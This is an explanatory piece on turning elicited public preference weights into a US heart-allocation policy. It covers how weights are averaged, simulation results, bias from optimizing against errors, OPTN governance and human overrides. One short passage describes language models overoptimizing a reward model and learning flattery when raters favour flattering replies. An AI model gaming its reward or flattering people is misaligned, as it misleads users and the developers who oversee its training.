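| Life years gained per donor heart | 5–22 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
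| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 4 points |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate, patients from deprived communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Distance each heart travels | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 | 540 miles |

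In the yearly totals shown to respondents, one more life year per heart equals about 3,500 life years, and four more points of waiting-list survival equal about 195 fewer deaths. Under the average weights, these gains count the same, so preventing one death on the waiting list counts as much as gaining about 18 life years through transplants.

### How well the weights predict

The fitted models correctly predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80.0% when ties were excluded. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers also accepted predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 in utility. That is a generous threshold for a near-tie, because 0.1 is worth 4.6 life years per heart to someone with the average weights, and the optimized policy's advantage over the current rules is only 0.133.

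Each person answered ten test questions, so each person's score has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The standard deviation of scores between people was 16 points, so chance could explain most of the variation. The average over all 26 people is more reliable, with a margin of error of about 6 points. But people gave the test answers straight after their other answers, which makes this the weakest of the five kinds of test described earlier.

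Half of the respondents had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which predicted the test answers. The best accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the linear weights of the same people, a difference of four answers out of 130. The result supports using the simpler model, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless, and the test did not include the strongest language models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

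The larger doubt is whose preferences these are. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 respondents had doctorates. Only one lived in the US South. The researchers note that 26 is about the number of large US transplant centres, but the respondents did not represent those centres. The researchers also excluded another 22 people, who left the interview after about eight questions on average. They may have been busy, but if people who disliked trading survival against fairness were more likely to leave, the average underrepresents their views. A hierarchical model could have used the roughly 180 answers these 22 people gave.

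### Combining 26 sets of weights

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the respondents' weights. The policy that is best under the average weights also maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. If each person's weights are accurate to within some margin, the average is too. The researchers describe averaging as one option among several and mention rules that protect fairness or discourage people from misreporting their preferences.

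Averaging people's weights requires a common scale, because choices alone can't show whether one person cares more than another. One option is to make each person's weights add up to 1. The paper's formula instead makes the squares of the weights add up to 1, which gives more influence to people with broad concerns. Someone who cares equally about all six outcomes gets a weight of 0.41 on each, for a total of 2.45, while someone who cares about only one outcome gets a total of 1. Neither scale is neutral, so designers should check whether the choice of scale changes the recommended policy.

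An average can also hide disagreement. The weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Weights can't be negative, so this spread means a few people gave the outcome far more weight than most did. For example, the figures would fit 23 people with a weight of 0.04 and three with 0.55. The median would then be 0.04, less than half the mean.

Taking the median of people's weights or holding a vote can select a different policy from averaging the weights. Suppose that 60 people give life years a weight of 0.6 and fairness 0.4, while 40 people give them 0.1 and 0.9. Policy X scores 1.0 on life years and 0.3 on fairness, and policy Y scores 0.5 and 0.9. The median weights and a majority vote both select X, but the mean weights select Y.

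| Whose weights | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 people | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| The 40 people | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| The average of all 100 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Y wins under the average weights because the smaller group has much more to lose. X wins a vote by 60 to 40 and also wins under the median weights, which are those of the larger group. The mean accounts for how much is at stake for each person, but it depends on the scale chosen for their utilities. Medians and votes depend less on that scale and are harder to influence by exaggerating, but they can ignore a minority with a strong claim. If the rules select different policies, the people responsible for the system should see those policies and choose between them openly.

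Some groups can also refuse to take part. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so in principle every region can gain. But a policy that treats all patients equally often takes so many organs from regions with many donors that they would be better off alone. Okada therefore maximizes total benefit under the constraint that (almost) no region loses from the merger. A weight on fairness would not guarantee this, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh any region's loss.

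### From weights to a policy

To turn the average weights into a policy, Zilberstein and colleagues used the real sequence of donors and patients from January to March 2019. They gave an optimization program the whole sequence in advance and computed which patient should have received each heart. They then trained a small neural network to imitate these decisions without information about later donors and patients. For each heart, the network adjusts every patient's predicted life years to account for the other five outcomes and for the value of keeping that patient available for a later heart.

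They tested the policy in a simulation of April to December 2019:

| Outcome | Current rules | Life years only | Optimized policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, deprived communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
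| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Utility relative to perfect foresight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The "life years only" policy ignores the elicited weights and gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. It still achieves 92% of the optimized policy's improvement over the current rules. Using the weights adds the remaining 0.011 in utility, mostly by raising the transplant rate for patients from deprived communities by 5.4 points, but it reduces the gain per heart by about a tenth of a life year. Many people would think that worthwhile, but the improvement is much smaller than the increase from 0.66 to 0.95.

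Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight, yet it hardly affected the comparison because the policies differed by at most 0.3 points. The example question asked about a difference of 14 points. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately asked about imaginary outcomes over wide ranges so that the answers would stay useful if the available policies changed, but this meant that many questions concerned choices that nobody currently has. Once simulations show which outcomes are achievable, designers should add some questions within that narrower range.

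The ratios in the last row also depend on where the utility scale starts. Suppose the range for survival had started at 80% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth as much as before. Neither people's preferences nor the ranking of the policies would change, but the ratio for the current rules would fall from 0.66 to 0.47. A sounder measure is the share of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight that a policy closes, which is 84% for the optimized policy and 77% for the one that considers only life years.

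More fundamentally, the researchers scored the policy with the same utility function they had used to build it. A high score shows that the optimization worked, not that people would like the result. The researchers could test that by showing respondents the outcomes in the table without the policies' names and asking which they prefer. Asking new respondents would be an even better test.

### Why optimization selects a model's errors

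Even a model that is right on average will tend to be wrong about the option it ranks first, because an option can come first by being good or by benefiting from an error. Suppose the true values of the options have a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are independent and equally variable. The model then picks the option with the highest predicted value:

| Number of options | Predicted value of the top option | Its true value | True value of the best option |
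|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

All the values are averages, in standard deviations from the typical option. The chosen option is worth half of what the model predicts, and the gap grows with the number of options. Searching more widely still helps here, because the errors are unrelated to the true values. A wider search can do harm when the model leaves out something people care about. If a model ignores noise and quiet flats cost more, a wider search for cheap flats will find noisier ones.

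This problem affects the heart policies' estimated life years, which account for about 90% of the optimized policy's gain over the current rules. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulation relies on statistical estimates. The policies also use predicted life years to choose patients. If both use the same estimates, as the paper's description suggests, a patient whose benefit the model overestimates is more likely to get the heart, and the simulation then counts the overestimate as a real gain. The current rules don't choose patients by this prediction, so its errors inflate their results much less. The increase from 4.5 to 10.1 life years is therefore probably too large. Scoring all the policies with a second survival model, fitted to different patients, would show by how much.

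Reward models for language models have the same weakness. If a program generates 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high. Training a language model against the reward model also changes which replies it writes, and can lead it to produce kinds of reply that annotators never rated, where the scores are least reliable. Developers therefore usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and they can collect human ratings of its new replies.

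New ratings help only if they reflect what people want. If people rate flattering replies higher, as they did in the PRISM-X experiment, the reward model may predict the ratings correctly and still reward flattery. Comparing its scores with new ratings would not reveal the problem, so developers also need a separate measure, such as whether the advice turned out to be right.

Considering fewer options also limits the damage. For an agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, Vayanos and colleagues used historical data to generate a set of candidate policies, then chose one by asking about the agency's values. This may miss the best possible policy, but people can inspect every candidate beforehand. The researchers also included ease of interpretation as an attribute of each policy. The heart policy depends on a neural network, which is harder for a committee or a patient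 to check.

### Who approves the objective

Until a new system is approved, US donor hearts go to adults according to 68 priority tiers based on medical urgency, blood type and distance, and by waiting time within each tier. OPTN had been working on a points score for hearts, like the one for lungs, but in July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, paused all new work on such scores. According to HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025), organizations were offering organs to patients out of order, and the agency wanted to deal with this first. HRSA's *A Year in Review* describes the pause as lasting until this problem has been corrected. Several members of OPTN's heart committee feared the pause would make patients less safe, according to minutes from July 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

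In lung allocation, elicited weights changed after launch. According to Valapour and colleagues, preference exercises settled the weights for biological difficulty and patient access, while the lung committee wanted further analysis of the weights for urgency, survival and efficient placement. In November 2025, OPTN's Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight for placement from its initial 10% of the score to 15% and reduce all the other weights proportionally. Urgency, for example, fell from 25% to 23.6%, so the ratio of placement to urgency rose from 0.40 to 0.64. The Board also approved a new formula for converting distance into points.

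OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that out-of-order allocation had risen since the lung score began in 2023, and that shorter distances should simplify logistics and help organizations follow the list. This may be a good reason to change the score, but it concerns how organizations will behave rather than what outcomes people want. The Board had not found that people cared more about distance. If the Board had a utility function for outcomes, it could keep the weights unchanged, add the new information to the simulation and look for a better policy.

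The evidence for acting quickly was mixed. The minutes in OPTN (2025) show that out-of-order allocation of lungs had already fallen almost to where it was before the score began. The lung committee had little time for modelling, and found that deaths on the waiting list rose once placement counted for more than 15%. Its members were all uncomfortable with making a change then. They voted nine to none, with three abstentions, to recommend 15% only if the Board decided it had to act. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the lung score, reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since 2023.

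Most public comments that OPTN displays with the proposal oppose the change. Directors of lung programs in California and Washington objected that it took effect on May 7, 2026 without public comment. One critic later partly reversed their position, arguing that a score that strongly rewards urgency gives hospitals a reason to list patients at the most extreme stage of illness, and that giving distance more weight could reduce this incentive. Respondents in a preference study can't be expected to foresee such effects, which is another reason to monitor a policy after launch.

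The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the Board takes public comments and then adopts it permanently. A preference model could have a similar expiry date, so that someone has to approve its objective again for the model to stay in use.

### Reviewing and overriding recommendations

People can also overrule individual recommendations. For each donated organ, software ranks the eligible patients, and organ procurement organizations are supposed to make offers in that order. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that these organizations skipped patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier. The rate was 15.2% in June 2025. Some skips may save organs that would otherwise be wasted, but the article cites reporting in *The New York Times* that favouritism and convenience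 explain part of the increase.

The override rate is therefore weak evidence of whether human review catches errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer overrules 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, which makes 30 good overrides and 95 bad ones. If every override of a correct recommendation leads to a worse decision, the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115, even though the reviewer caught most of the system's errors.

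Designers can test reviewers by mixing simulated cases that contain known errors, such as a wrong blood test, with cases that contain none. They need to measure both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overrule correct recommendations, since someone who overrules everything will catch every error. Reviewers may miss many errors, as people did in the experiment with swapped AI replies. Seeing consequences can help, as the exchange rates did in the lung exercise. Neither example measures how well doctors review organ offers, but both suggest showing reviewers what a recommendation would lead to instead of asking them to confirm it.

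Overrides can also improve the model if each record includes the recommended option, the chosen one, the reason and what happened afterwards. An override is evidence about preferences only if the reviewer had the same facts as the system and weighed them differently. If a hospital skipped a patient because of a fever that day, the weights may be fine and the system needs more recent data. Analysts should also keep the cases in which reviewers accepted the recommendation, because a model fitted only to overrides would learn from an unusual set of cases.

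Poor records make all of this harder. OPTN (2026) noted in its April minutes that organizations had previously tracked consistently only the organs that someone received. Without records of the other offers, nobody can tell how often skipping patients saved an organ and how often the organ went to waste anyway. A working group has since written a standard definition of an offer that requires electronic documentation.

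Heart allocation already has a more structured kind of override. A hospital that thinks a patient's official status understates their urgency can ask a review board for an exception, with a justification. Many similar requests can indicate a gap in the rules. In September 2025, members of the heart committee noted in OPTN (2025) that some patients on temporary mechanical support did not meet the criteria for the second-highest status and had no direct way to qualify for the third. Their hospitals might have to request an exception until the policy changed. A designer who saw this pattern in a preference model would add the missing category instead of adjusting the weights.

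### When to ask again

An unexpected result after launch doesn't always mean that the preferences were wrong. What to do depends on what has changed:

| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Patients live longer after a transplant | Run the optimization again with the same weights |
| Options | An outcome falls outside the range in the questions | Ask new questions that cover it |
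| Behaviour | Organizations stop following the list | Change the rules or enforce them, and simulate the result |
| Preferences | New answers differ from the old ones by more than a retest would | Repeat the interviews |
| Attributes | People complain about an effect that nobody measured | Reconsider the list of outcomes |

The heart study has an example of the second kind. Its questions covered 5 to 22 life years per heart, but the current rules produced 4.53 in the simulation. Although the shortfall is small, the researchers had to assume that the linear utility function still holds outside the range they had asked about.

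Detecting a change in preferences requires regular sampling. Each year, the people running the system could ask a few of the original questions to a small group that includes some of the original respondents. If the original respondents now answer differently, they may have changed their minds. A difference found only among new respondents may instead come from how they were recruited.

Missing attributes are harder to detect, because a system can do well on everything it measures. After pressure from doctors and families, the UK's transplant service announced on December 2, 2026 that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), the old rules placed children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and children waited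 five times as long. None of the six outcomes in the US heart study would have revealed such a gap, since none compares waiting times by age and the simulation covered only adults. A system should therefore report results for groups that aren't part of its objective, and patients and doctors should have a way to get new outcomes added.
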